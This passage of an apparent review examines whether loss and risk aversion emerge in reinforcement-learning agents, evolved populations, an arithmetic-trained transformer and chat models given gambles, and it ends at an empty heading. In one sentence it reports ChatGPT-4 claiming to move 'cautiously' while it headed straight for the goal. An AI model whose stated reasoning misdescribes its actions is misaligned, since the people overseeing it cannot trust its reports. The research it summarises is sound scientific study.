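*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared learning agents with real mice and found that the agents did not become cautious. Eight thirsty mice tried to reach water in a hexagonal arena with obstacles while a robot chased them and blew a puff of air at any mouse it caught. In a simulated copy of the arena, an agent earned 1 for reaching the goal uncaught and lost 1 if the simulated robot caught it. The agent used TDMPC-2, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan.

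The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of runs and the agent in about 80%, but they behaved very differently. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, and none of the agent's did. The mice visited 77% of the arena, while the agent's direct routes covered 21.3%. The mice paused near the entrance in about 27.7% of runs and averaged 14.04 steps, while the agent never paused and averaged 7.09. The mice avoided the robot after a single puff, but the agent usually needed several.

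The agent's behaviour may have been close to the best available under its rewards. If its discount factor was 0.97 and moving at a mouse's pace would have given it a mouse's success rate, the fast route's average reward of 0.6 would be worth about 0.48 when discounted over seven steps. The slow route's average of 0.72 would be worth about 0.47 over fourteen. The penalty for being caught was only as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Han and colleagues suggest that without permanent failure, agents give too little weight to rare but fatal risks. Mice, by contrast, evolved in conditions where being caught meant death.

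Han and colleagues had to add two mechanisms to make the agent behave more like a mouse. The first multiplied the penalties in its stored experiences by 200 whenever it learned from them. This made the agent explore more and follow walls, but it still did not wait at the entrance, and a general penalty for surprising events did not fix this. The second mechanism lowered the value of situations where the estimated values of the agent's possible actions differed widely, as they did when the robot appeared. With both mechanisms, the agent paused in about 32.4% of runs and took 13.89 steps on average. The overlap between the places it visited and those the mice visited rose from 20.9% to 86.1%.

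That last figure reflects only which places the agent visited, not how often or in what order. The modified agent still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did, and its behaviour was sensitive to the strength of the second penalty. Han and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4, an older language model, steer the simulated mouse in fewer trials. It often headed straight in, even as it described "moving cautiously towards the goal" in its written reasoning.

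### Evolving separate learning rates

In theory, an agent that learns more from bad surprises than from good ones becomes risk averse. Whether selection favours such an agent depends on the environment. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, let populations of 1,000 agents evolve for thousands of generations. The agents played two-armed bandits, repeatedly choosing between two options whose payoffs they had to discover. Each agent inherited one learning rate for good surprises, another for bad surprises, and a parameter for how randomly it chose.

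When the steadier option paid more on average, agents evolved a higher learning rate for bad surprises than for good ones. When the more variable option paid more, they usually evolved a higher rate for good surprises. Homma and Takezawa then gave each agent four different tasks in its lifetime. If the variable option was better in at least one of them, the rate for good surprises evolved to be higher on average. A strong reaction to bad results would have driven agents away from the variable option even when it was better, while a weak reaction still let them find the steadier option when that was better.

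Homma and Takezawa next tested the evolved agents on pairs of options with equal averages. More agents settled on the steadier option when the averages were positive, and more chose the variable one when they were negative. The share of agents that shifted towards risk in this way was 45.1% when one of the four tasks in their evolutionary past had rewarded risk, 51.8% when two had, and 55.4% when three had. Since only about half the agents shifted, the pattern is a better description of the population than of a typical agent.

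The hot stove effect is one likely reason that these agents avoid risk at all, even though they learn more from good surprises. Once they stop choosing an option, they get no new information about it. Homma and Takezawa also set every agent's initial estimates to zero. When payoffs are mostly positive, the first option an agent tries soon looks better than the other, and the agent may never go back to the other option. When payoffs are mostly negative, whatever the agent tries looks worse than the alternative, so it keeps switching and gives the variable option more chances. The initial estimates therefore partly built in zero as the dividing line between gains and losses. Agents with a single learning rate evolved the same pattern, so it does not depend on treating good and bad surprises differently. The pattern is a change in risk attitude between gains and losses, and the tasks did not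 measure λ.

Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, examined more closely when it helps to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, which they call positivity bias. They also studied the tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of the results. Each of 1,000 agents made 160 choices between two options that returned +1 or −1. After each generation, the program removed the 50 agents that had chosen the better option least often and duplicated the 50 that had chosen it most often. Hoxha and colleagues ran each experiment for 200 generations and repeated it 100 times.

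| Environment | Runs that evolved positivity bias | Runs that evolved repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, options win 5% and 95% of the time | 100% | 84% |
| Stable, options win 45% and 55% of the time | 100% | 0% |
| Stable, options win 5% and 55% of the time | 100% | 52% |
| Stable, options win 45% and 95% of the time | 36% | 80% |
| Options swap once, at a fixed time | 100% | 0% |
| Options swap 7 times, at fixed times | 96% | 0% |
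| Options swap 31 times, at fixed times | 0% | 0% |

Positivity bias helps in most of these environments because it exaggerates the difference between the options, so an unlucky result is less likely to make the agent abandon the better one. The advantage disappears where wins are common, because losses are rarer and more informative, and where the better and worse options swap every few choices, because a loss may mean that they have just swapped. Repeating earlier choices helps once an agent has found the better option, but is harmful if that option may soon become the worse one.

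Both sets of simulations suggest that selection favours learning more from good surprises than from bad ones across a wide range of conditions, the opposite of what a simple account of loss aversion would predict. Greater sensitivity to bad results evolved mainly where wins were common, conditions changed quickly or caution led to better outcomes. Even there, it affected how agents learned, not how they valued a stated loss.

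### Why the rule of reproduction matters

Other researchers have let agents' attitudes to risk evolve directly, using gambles with the same expected value. Agents then earn the same on average whatever their attitude to risk, so any preference that evolves, other than by chance, must come from how payoffs turn into offspring.

In *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013), each agent gambles once in its life. It inherits a probability of winning, and the prize is 1 divided by that probability. An agent with a probability of 1 always gets 1, while an agent with a probability of 0.1 has a one in ten chance of getting 10 and otherwise gets nothing. Agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. If selection favored no particular probability, the average inherited probability would stay around 0.5. In populations of 100, it rose to about 0.69, meaning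 the agents became risk averse. Risk aversion appeared only in populations of fewer than about 1,000.

Population size matters because a big win also raises the total that everyone's payoffs are divided by. Suppose 99 agents take a sure payoff of 1, and one agent gambles on a one-in-ten chance of 10 and otherwise gets nothing. If the gambler wins, it gets 10/109 of the next generation, or about 9.2 offspring. Its expected number of offspring is therefore about 0.92, compared with 1 if it had also taken the sure payoff. In a population of 10,000, the same gambler could expect 0.999.

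Risk aversion also evolved when Hintze and colleagues split a population of 16,384 into 128 groups of 128, however many agents moved between groups. They connect this with estimates that people lived in groups of about 150 for much of their history. But the preference faded when every agent also received a large enough basic payoff, or when agents gambled many times in their lives. Selection therefore favoured caution only about rare gambles with high stakes. The result is risk aversion rather than loss aversion, because no payoff was below zero and Hintze and colleagues did not distinguish gains from losses.

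Selecting only the top scorers can produce the opposite result. In *The adaptive value of probability distortion and risk-seeking in macaques' decision-making* (2021), Nioche, Rougier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new agents from the highest-scoring ones. Each agent had one parameter for the curvature of its value function and another for how it distorted probabilities. More than 95% of the final population sought risk, and more than 95% overweighted small probabilities. An unlikely gamble with a large prize usually pays nothing, but the agents at the top of the ranking are mostly those that took such gambles and won.

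Nioche and colleagues compared these agents with nine macaques that made 256,976 choices between gambles for tokens, which they exchanged for a sweet drink. The macaques also gave small probabilities too much weight. Like the simulated agents, they sought risk when facing losses, but they avoided it when facing gains. The simulation did not reproduce this difference. It also could not produce loss aversion, because the agents had no separate weight for losses and the simulated gambles paid a prize or nothing. The result depended on how strict selection was. When 45% or more of the agents could reproduce, the final population avoided risk and gave small probabilities too little weight.

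Roos and Nau (2009), in *Conditionally Risky Behavior vs Expected Value Maximization in Evolutionary Games*, found a mixture of the two attitudes when agents made two choices in a row. Each choice was between a sure 4 and an even chance of 8 or nothing. Under one strategy, an agent gambled first, then took the sure 4 if it had won and gambled again if it had lost. Its total payoff had a 50% chance of being 12, a 25% chance of being 8 and a 25% chance of being zero. The average was 8, as it was for every other strategy.

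In Roos and Nau's simulation, all six strategies did equally well when agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. Roos and Nau then paired agents at random and let the one with the higher total reproduce. The strategy of gambling first and stopping after a win now grew to more than two-thirds of the population. Against an agent that always plays safe, it wins half the time and ties a quarter of the time, so it reproduces in 62.5% of such pairings. The size of its occasional losses does not matter, because an agent that loses by 8 is no worse off than one that loses by 1.

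Playing safe when ahead and gambling when behind resembles the behaviour prospect theory describes, with the expected total as the reference point. However, the agents never faced a loss, and the behaviour's advantage disappeared when they made only one choice. The same rule might favour this behaviour in AI systems if developers repeatedly kept whichever version scored higher, regardless of the margin.

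### Strategies learned by limited networks

According to the theory of resource rationality, limits on a learner can produce human-like shortcuts. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, tested this with recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next. They trained the networks on many different two-armed bandits, so that each network learned a general strategy for exploring new ones. They also penalised each network according to how much information its connections stored, and varied the strength of the penalty. Heavily penalised networks had to use simple strategies.

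The most restricted networks mostly chose whichever option currently looked better. Less restricted networks also considered their uncertainty about each option, and they earned more. Binz and Endres compared the networks with 44 people who had each played 20 bandit tasks of ten choices each, and found that different people matched networks with different limits. For 42 of the 44, the family of networks predicted choices much better than a rule that considered only estimated values. It also predicted the whole group's choices better than either of two standard exploration strategies.

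The networks learned from rewards alone, and the human choices were used only for comparison afterwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that limits can produce human-like strategies in the strong sense. However, it was about exploration, and the analysis did not test whether the networks weighted losses more heavily than gains.

### Loss aversion written in by hand

Many papers on "loss-averse" learners are not evidence that the bias emerges, because the programmers built it in. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) multiplied a trading agent's losses by between 1.5 and 3 before the agent learned from them. Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 brought no consistent benefit, and higher ones reduced returns. *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* built the value function and probability weights of prospect theory, a theory of human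 choice, into the learning rule of several interacting agents. The agents then overbid in auctions, as people often do.

The term "loss aversion" can also refer to a different bias. In Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, two agents repeatedly compete for a large and a small reward. The programmers reduced an agent's reward whenever its partner had recently earned more, and the agents learned to take turns sooner. This penalty is closer to envy than to loss aversion, because an agent can earn less than its partner without losing anything.

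Such experiments can show how a bias affects an agent that already has it. Han and colleagues' modified agent is an example, because a factor of 200 on bad experiences is an extreme form of hand-written loss aversion. Only their standard agent, which had no such factor, can show whether caution emerges.

When a bias emerges in a simulation, the simulated conditions are sufficient to produce it. Chen claims only that losses that end an episode are sufficient. Such conditions may not be necessary, and Homma and Takezawa got the same pattern with one learning rate as with two. A simulation also cannot establish that a particular AI system's training meets the conditions. That requires examining the training, including whether a loss cuts off later rewards, whether the system learns about options it rejects, and whether developers select for average scores or only for the highest ones. How dangerous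 a task seems is a poor guide to whether its training meets them, because in the mouse arena the standard agent's rewards gave it little reason to be careful.

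## A small network trained only on arithmetic

Unlike those simulated agents, language models learn by predicting text. In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) pretrained a small language model, Arithmetic-GPT, only on arithmetic. This is the most direct test so far of the strong claim, because the training data contained no human choices or descriptions of them. The model's internal representations predicted people's choices between gambles better than prospect theory did, and a value curve derived from them was steeper for losses than for gains. The predictive result is solid, but it is little evidence of bias. There is much weaker evidence for the steeper loss curve, which is closer to loss aversion.

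### How the network learned

Arithmetic-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with about 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It started with random parameters and learned to predict the next symbol in equations such as 0.5 × 100 = +50 and 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. Its vocabulary contained the whole numbers from 0 to 300, arithmetic signs and a few special markers, including one for an unknown probability. Each training set had a million equations, which multiply probabilities by amounts and add or subtract the results, as in the expected-value calculation for the $6 coin.

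Zhu and colleagues trained separate networks on four versions of the data. In the "uniform" version, all probabilities from 0 to 1 and all amounts from 0 to 300 were equally common. The "ecological" version imitated how often people come across different numbers. By its formulas, about 60% of probabilities lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, compared with 20% in the uniform version, and amounts between 1 and 10 are almost as common as amounts between 10 and 100. The other two versions used the same numbers but spoiled the answers, giving them the wrong sign half the time. (A note to the results describes these answers as missing altogether, apart from a random sign.)

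The networks trained on correct answers learned to calculate well. On new sums with ecological numbers, the ecological network assigned the exact answer an average probability of 97.8%. LLaMA-3-70B, a 2024 language model from Meta with about 7,000 times as many parameters, got even the whole-number part right in 38.8% of such sums.

### Predicting what people chose

Most of the human data on gambles came from choices13k, a set of online experiments in which 15,153 people chose between pairs of gambles in 13,006 problems. Zhu and colleagues left out the trials in which people saw the results of their choices. For each remaining problem, they gave the trained network the expected-value sum for each gamble and for the difference between the two. They recorded the network's last-layer embeddings, each a list of 320 numbers that it computes internally, and ignored its answers. They then used logistic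 regression to find the weights on these numbers that best reproduced the share of people who picked each gamble.

The table shows how much of the variation in those shares each method explained. In the second column, the regression learned its weights from 90% of the problems and predicted the shares for the other 10%.

| Source of the predictions | Fitted to all problems | Tested on held-back problems |
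|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological numbers, spoiled answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers, spoiled answers | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, embeddings of the gambles in words | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, its own choices | 14.2% | Not reported |
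| Prospect theory | 51.5% | Not reported |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% | Not reported |
| Network trained directly on the human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

The two columns measure fit slightly differently, so scores are only roughly comparable across them. This is probably why the untrained network scores higher in the second. In the first column, the ecological network leads prospect theory by about 19 points, but its three embeddings give the regression up to 960 numbers, while prospect theory has a handful of parameters. Prospect theory would probably lose little accuracy on new problems, so it is fairer to compare the network's 57.7% with something close to 51.5% for prospect theory, a lead of about 6 points.

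Learning to calculate mattered far more than the choice of training numbers. Training on correct answers raised the score on held-back problems by 18 or 19 points, while switching from uniform to ecological numbers added 1.3 points. Zhu and colleagues varied the frequencies of probabilities and amounts separately, and all nine combinations scored between 55.5% and 57.7%. Cutting the training set from a million equations to 10,000 made no difference.

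The untrained network is an important control. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) found that untrained language models can predict how long people take to read and how their brains respond, and that larger ones usually do so better. A larger network gives the regression more numbers to combine, whether or not it has learned anything. This may help explain why a version of Arithmetic-GPT with only 30,000 parameters, and embeddings of just 16 numbers, scored 30.6%. Training raised the full-size network's score from 33.1% to 57.7% without changing the length of its embeddings.

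Arithmetic-GPT also predicted choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. In two datasets, the ecological network explained 67.8% and 95.5% of the variation, compared with 53.4% and 36.1% for hyperbolic discounting. The way Zhu and colleagues converted the choices into arithmetic may have contributed to this result. They treat an annual discount factor of 0.85 as equivalent to a daily factor of 0.99, but a payment that keeps 99% of its value each day keeps less than 3% after a year. If they used the factors as printed, they discounted delays given in days far more steeply than delays given in years. The inputs would then have contained a pattern resembling hyperbolic discounting before the network processed them.

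### The regression supplied the preferences

Arithmetic-GPT never chose between gambles. The regression turned its embeddings into choices, and the regression learned how to do so from people.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding held just two numbers for a bet: the chance of winning times the prize, and the chance of losing times the loss. For the $6 coin, they would be 3 and 2.5. A regression fitted to the choices of people who want gains twice as large as losses would give the second number twice the weight of the first. If it were fitted to people who care more about gains, it would give the first number more weight. The embedding would be the same in both cases, so it has no loss aversion of its own.

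A model's embeddings can predict human choices even when the model does not choose as people do. A regression on LLaMA's embeddings of the gambles explained 66.2% of the variation in human choices, but when Zhu and colleagues had LLaMA choose between the same gambles, its choices explained only 14.2%.

Beating the expected-value baseline doesn't show that the network is biased either. The baseline gives the regression only the difference between the two expected values, while the embeddings may also carry information about the separate probabilities and amounts, which people respond to. A regression on an unbiased network's embeddings could therefore predict biased people's choices well. A useful check would be to fit the same regression to simulated choosers who weigh gains more than losses. If the embeddings predicted their choices equally well, the high score for real people would not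 be evidence of anything specifically human in the network.

The comparison with prospect theory has a further weakness. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) notes that in one set of human judgments, prospect theory came within about 5% of the lowest error that any model using the same information could reach, but flexible models fitted to newer data, including choices13k, cut prospect theory's error by nearly half. Some of the extra accuracy may reflect how researchers collected the data rather than how people value gambles. In choices13k, people's choices were split unusually evenly between gambles even when one was plainly better.

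### A value curve with λ = 1.4

The evidence for loss aversion in the network itself comes from a separate analysis that did not use human choices. Zhu and colleagues fed the ecological network amounts from −300 to +300 and recorded its embedding of each. They then used multidimensional scaling to reduce each embedding from 320 numbers to one, preserving the distances between embeddings as closely as possible. Plotted against the amounts, these values formed a curve that was steeper for losses than for gains and flattened for large amounts of either.

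Prospect theory's value function fitted this curve best with λ = 1.4, α = 0.42 and β = 0.45. A similar analysis of probabilities gave γ = 0.58, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61 for gains. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the curves match human ones quantitatively. The λ falls within the range of published averages for people, but both exponents lie below the range of 0.5 to 0.9 that they give as typical of people.

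Because the two exponents differ, a loss weighs λ = 1.4 times as much as an equal gain only when the amount is 1. Under the fitted formula, the ratio is about 1.61 at 100 and about 1.66 at 300. Someone who valued money this way, and gave both sides of a coin equal weight, would risk losing $5 on a coin flip only if they could win at least about $12.50.

Nothing suggests that the network would act this way. Its output for the $6 coin should be +0.5, because it learned to give correct expected values and nearly always does. A program that used Arithmetic-GPT to calculate each option's value and then chose the larger would accept the coin. Any bias would be in how the network arranges numbers internally, not in its answers. The accuracy of those answers also makes it hard to use the network as support for another of Zhu and colleagues' ideas, that people may depart from expected value mainly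 because they miscalculate it.

The curves of the uniform network, the networks with spoiled answers and LLaMA all showed fewer human-like distortions than the ecological network's. But the uniform network still predicted human choices almost as well as the ecological network, so the human-like value curve cannot be the main reason that the embeddings predict people's choices.

### How much the method shapes the curve

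Reducing 320 numbers to one discards a great deal of information, and the shape that remains depends partly on the method. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) shows that data with a simple underlying order can appear as a horseshoe when only the distances between near neighbours are informative. According to *Manifold learning* (2023), a review, such a shape may be an artefact of a lost dimension. Along a single axis, the points near each end of a horseshoe crowd together, which in a plot of amounts would look like diminishing sensitivity to large gains and losses.

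Such an artefact would affect both ends equally, so it would not by itself make the curve steeper for losses than for gains. It also cannot fully explain the curvature, because the same method gave less human-like curves for the other networks. But Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error for the λ of 1.4, and they note that the curves have jumps that smooth functions don't capture.

Work on larger models confirms that the method matters. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) takes groups of numbers, with the numbers in each group about ten times larger than those in the last, and reduces the models' embeddings of them to a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Partial least squares (PLS) looks for the direction that best tracks the sizes of the numbers. The paper then measures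 how much the gaps between groups grow from one to the next. A growth factor of 10 would mean that the model spaces numbers evenly, and a factor of 1 would mean that it spaces them by their logarithms. The factor was 0.83 with PCA and 2.62 with PLS for LLaMA-2-7B, and 1.05 with PCA and 14.87 with PLS for Mistral-7B. The same model can therefore appear to compress large numbers heavily or not at all. Multidimensional scaling is more like PCA, since it does not use the sizes of the numbers to choose the line.

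### Where the steeper losses could come from

Rank-based coding might explain the steeper loss side, but it requires an asymmetry between gains and losses that the training data did not include. Stewart and colleagues found that the frequency of payments into UK bank accounts fell with their size according to a power law with an exponent of −0.93. For payments out, the exponent was −0.96, which means that small amounts were relatively more common among losses. Their account of loss aversion depends on this difference. Arithmetic-GPT's ecological amounts all came from one distribution with an exponent of −0.945, exactly halfway between the two. A system that ranked amounts against that distribution would treat gains and losses equally and have a λ of 1.

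The form of the sums may have introduced a different asymmetry. Adding two positive products always gives a positive answer, but subtracting one from the other gives a negative answer about half the time. If additions and subtractions were equally common, about three-quarters of the training answers were positive. Negative amounts also appeared mostly as terms to subtract, and a minus sign in arithmetic does not represent a loss. The steeper curve below zero could therefore be a side effect of how the network handles signs. Training it on a mirrored set, with every plus and minus exchanged, would test this. If the steeper side moved to positive amounts, the λ of 1.4 would be unrelated to losses.

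### Human influence on the numbers

The ecological network meets the literal definition of the strong sense, but the numbers in its training data still reflect human life. Zhu and colleagues based the frequencies of amounts on bank records and the frequencies of probabilities on English phrases that express likelihood. Bank records result from many decisions to buy and sell, although the training data used only one exponent from them. The uniform network used neither source, and its curves were less human-like.

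Data that does not come from people could have the same effect. As Stewart and colleagues point out, power laws also describe the energies of earthquakes, so a system trained on measurements of nature could encounter a similar mix of many small numbers and few large ones. That mix might produce diminishing sensitivity, although it would give no reason for losses to weigh more than gains.

### Later studies of number representations

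*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) later examined parts of this argument in full-sized language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In all of them, the distance between two numbers' embeddings depended more on the ratio between the numbers than on the difference, so 10 and 100 were about as far apart as 100 and 1,000. Whole numbers in a large sample of web text followed a power law with an exponent of −0.77, which fits the idea that frequent small numbers lead a model to compress large ones. Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Cacioli did not change the frequencies to test their effect. Both studies concern diminishing sensitivity more than loss aversion, and Cacioli tested only positive numbers.

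Cacioli also found that this spacing of numbers need not affect a model's behaviour. Mistral's embeddings were spaced much like Llama's, but it correctly identified the larger of two written numbers only 50% of the time, because it favoured one answer position. In Llama, shifting an early layer's embeddings along the direction that tracks size changed the model's comparisons about four times as much as shifting them in a random direction. In a later layer, where the compressed spacing was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. The experiment tested one direction per layer, so the later layer might still use size in a way the test could not detect.

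*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma, a Google model, for whether an earlier gain or loss was final or still only on paper. The signal was easy to read from the model's internal activity, but changing it did not reliably change how much risk the model took. Zhu and colleagues derived Arithmetic-GPT's value curve from the embeddings in its last layer, but they did not alter those embeddings to see whether the curve affected anything the network did.

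Zhu and Griffiths later worked with others to get language models to explain human choices in words. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewards the models for predicting how often people choose each gamble. Because the models learn directly from human choice rates, any human-like bias they show would not be spontaneous even in the weak sense.

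## Gambles put to language models

Researchers can describe a bet to a full-sized language model and ask whether it accepts, which they could not do with Arithmetic-GPT. These models learned from human text, so any loss aversion they show can support only the weak claim. Most of the capable models show little loss aversion. In tests from June 2026, seven of nine models had a λ between 1.03 and 1.19. Framing effects and a dislike of unknown odds were more common, at least in models from 2023 and 2024.

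### Early experiments

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, treated a language model as a participant in psychology experiments, and later studies did the same. Jia and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework for evaluating how language models decide under uncertainty.

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models a version of Tversky and Kahneman's task. Each question presented a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the model accepted or rejected each amount in place of the gamble. The point where it switched showed how much it valued the gamble. Many answers had no clear switching point, because the model rejected one sure amount and then accepted a worse one. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave usable answers more than 80% of the time.

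GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were both less loss averse than the people in Tversky and Kahneman's study. This may be partly because the prompts stated the expected value of each gamble. GPT-4 Turbo's answers about losses were less reliable than GPT-4's, and it sometimes took bigger risks than its stated strategy allowed.

### Estimates of λ since 2025

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed for an experiment in Vietnam. They put each pair to each model 256 times and fitted prospect theory to each model's 8,960 choices. They wanted quick, intuitive answers like those people give in such experiments, so they switched off step-by-step reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values.

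Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models coin flips that combined every whole-dollar gain from $5 to $14 with every loss in the same range. They described the chance of accepting as

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G × G + β_L × L)

where G is the gain, L is the loss and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The ratio −β_L/β_G gives λ. If an extra dollar of loss counts against the bet twice as much as an extra dollar of gain counts for it, λ is 2. The term β₀ captures any general readiness or reluctance to gamble, whatever the amounts.

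In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested nine post-trained models from six developers. They ran each model 30 times on 90 choices, with amounts from £0.20 to £12 and a fresh prompt for every choice. A third of the choices were coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss, which the model could decline for a guaranteed £0. The estimates in the table come from these coin flips. The other choices involved only gains or only losses. "Poor fit" marks models whose choices prospect theory described badly.

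| Study | Model | Task | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | Gambles against sure amounts | Below the human estimate |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Lottery pairs | 0.01 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Lottery pairs | 0.01 (poor fit) |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Lottery pairs | 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Lottery pairs | 1.21 |
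| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lottery pairs | 1.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Lottery pairs | 1.91 (poor fit) |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Lottery pairs | 4.00 |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, thinking | Coin flips | About 1 |
| Marks and Vollberg | GPT-4o mini | Coin flips | 0.88 |
| Marks and Vollberg | Llama 3.1 70B | Coin flips | 1.03 |
| Marks and Vollberg | GPT-5 nano | Coin flips | 1.03 |
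| Marks and Vollberg | Gemini 3 Flash | Coin flips | 1.04 |
| Marks and Vollberg | Kimi K2.5 | Coin flips | 1.05 |
| Marks and Vollberg | GPT-5.2 | Coin flips | 1.08 |
| Marks and Vollberg | Grok 4.3 | Coin flips | 1.08 |
| Marks and Vollberg | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Coin flips | 1.19 |
| Marks and Vollberg | Llama 4 Maverick | Coin flips | 1.59 (poor fit) |

In Marks and Vollberg's set, the models with the highest and lowest values were also the two whose choices prospect theory described worst. Across all 90 choices, Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 31.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 22.8% of the time when it had the lower one, so the amounts had little effect on its answers. GPT-4o mini took the gamble more than half the time when it was the worse option. GPT-5 nano took 99.9% of the favourable gambles and 0.2% of the unfavourable ones.

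Even the modest values above 1 overstate how much losses weigh at larger stakes, because the fitted exponent was slightly lower for losses than for gains in all nine models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a loss weighs 1.19 times as much as an equal gain at £1 but only about 1.05 times as much at £10. For Llama 4 Maverick, the ratio falls from 1.59 to 1.16. Based on the fitted curves, every model except Llama 4 Maverick would usually accept a coin flip that wins £6 or loses £5.

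The models' λ is close to 1. Marks and Vollberg compare this with the human averages of 2.25 and 1.96 and conclude that the models are much less loss averse than people. By Yechiam and Zeif's estimate of 1.07, however, most of these models would be about as loss averse as a typical person.

Wang and colleagues' estimates vary far more, and some cannot describe a real attitude to losses. Taken literally, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B imply that it would accept an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000. Wang and colleagues attribute such values to irregular choices rather than stable preferences. The 4.00 for GPT-5 mini is suspiciously round and may be the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. Both models still met the study's lenient criteria for a reliable fit. On a scale where 0 means no better than a simple baseline and 1 means perfect prediction, Wang and colleagues' best fit scored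 0.225, while five of Marks and Vollberg's nine models scored above 0.6. This comparison is rough because the tasks and baselines differ.

The ban on calculating expected values may also explain part of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a λ of 1.50 under the ban, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash had a λ of 1.04 without it. The models and tasks differ in other ways, so a proper test would give one model the same gambles with and without the ban.

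### When the wording or the context changes

If λ measures a stable attitude to losses, it should not change when the odds are worded differently. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". For each model and phrase, they first found the numerical chance of a prize that the model was equally willing to accept in place of the phrase. They then rewrote the lotteries using the phrases closest to the original odds. The models' general attitude to risk changed little, but λ often shifted substantially, and for some smaller models it reached the limits of the fitting procedure. It also shifted for larger models, but less. The change resembles a framing effect, although the phrases matched the original numbers only approximately.

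Earlier choices in the same prompt can matter too. Marks and Vollberg gave GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 the gambles in three ways: one per prompt, one at a time with the model's previous answers in view, and all together in a list. They estimated λ from all the choices, including those with only gains or only losses. Kimi K2.5's λ rose from 1.07 to 1.18 and then 1.28. The gain was larger than the loss in most of the mixed gambles, so this rise would be expected if the model judged amounts by their rank among those in view. But GPT-5 nano's λ stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 in all three formats, so judging by rank is at most a partial explanation.

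### What induced fear does

Experiments on people suggest that fear from an unrelated source can raise λ. Tak and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in several open models, including the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. Without any induced emotion, the 4-billion-parameter version was neither loss averse nor noticeably risk averse in these tasks, since its λ was about 1 and it followed expected value closely when lotteries offered only gains. Without the written reasoning, the fits became unstable, and some models appeared more willing to accept a bet as the potential loss grew.

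One way to induce fear was to tell the model to act like a frightened person. Qwen3-4B then refused every coin flip, so its λ could not be calculated. The most generous offer was a $14 gain against a $5 loss, which a chooser with any λ above 2.8 would also refuse. But the model also almost stopped gambling when the worst possible result was winning nothing. The prompt therefore made it avoid risk in general, with no sign of a special sensitivity to losses. In its written reasoning, the model often treated fear as a role the user had asked it to play.

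The other method added a pattern associated with fear to the network's internal activity. The model then required an extra gain before it would accept any loss, which Tak and colleagues compare to an entry fee. Unlike a higher λ, an entry fee adds the same amount to the required gain whatever the stakes. With a fee of $3 and a λ of 1, for instance, a chooser wants $8 to risk $5 and $17 to risk $14. With no fee and a λ of 1.6, it wants $8 to risk $5 but $22.40 to risk $14. In some of the models, fear changed both the fee and how steeply the required gain rose with the possible loss.

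Tak and colleagues also tested for the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay for it. Economists often explain it by loss aversion, since selling an item means losing it. All the models they tested did the opposite. For small items such as mugs and notebooks, Qwen3-4B's average minimum selling price was $5.17, while its average maximum buying price was $7.89.

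Tak and colleagues thought the model might have inferred from the sale that the owner wanted to get rid of the item, so they told it that the item was a gift and that somebody else had asked to buy it. The average selling price was then $4.13, still well below the buying price. They suggest that training models to be helpful makes them name fair prices instead of prices that serve their own interests. Whatever the cause, the result doesn't support the idea that these models treat giving something up as an especially painful loss.

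### Gains rated above losses

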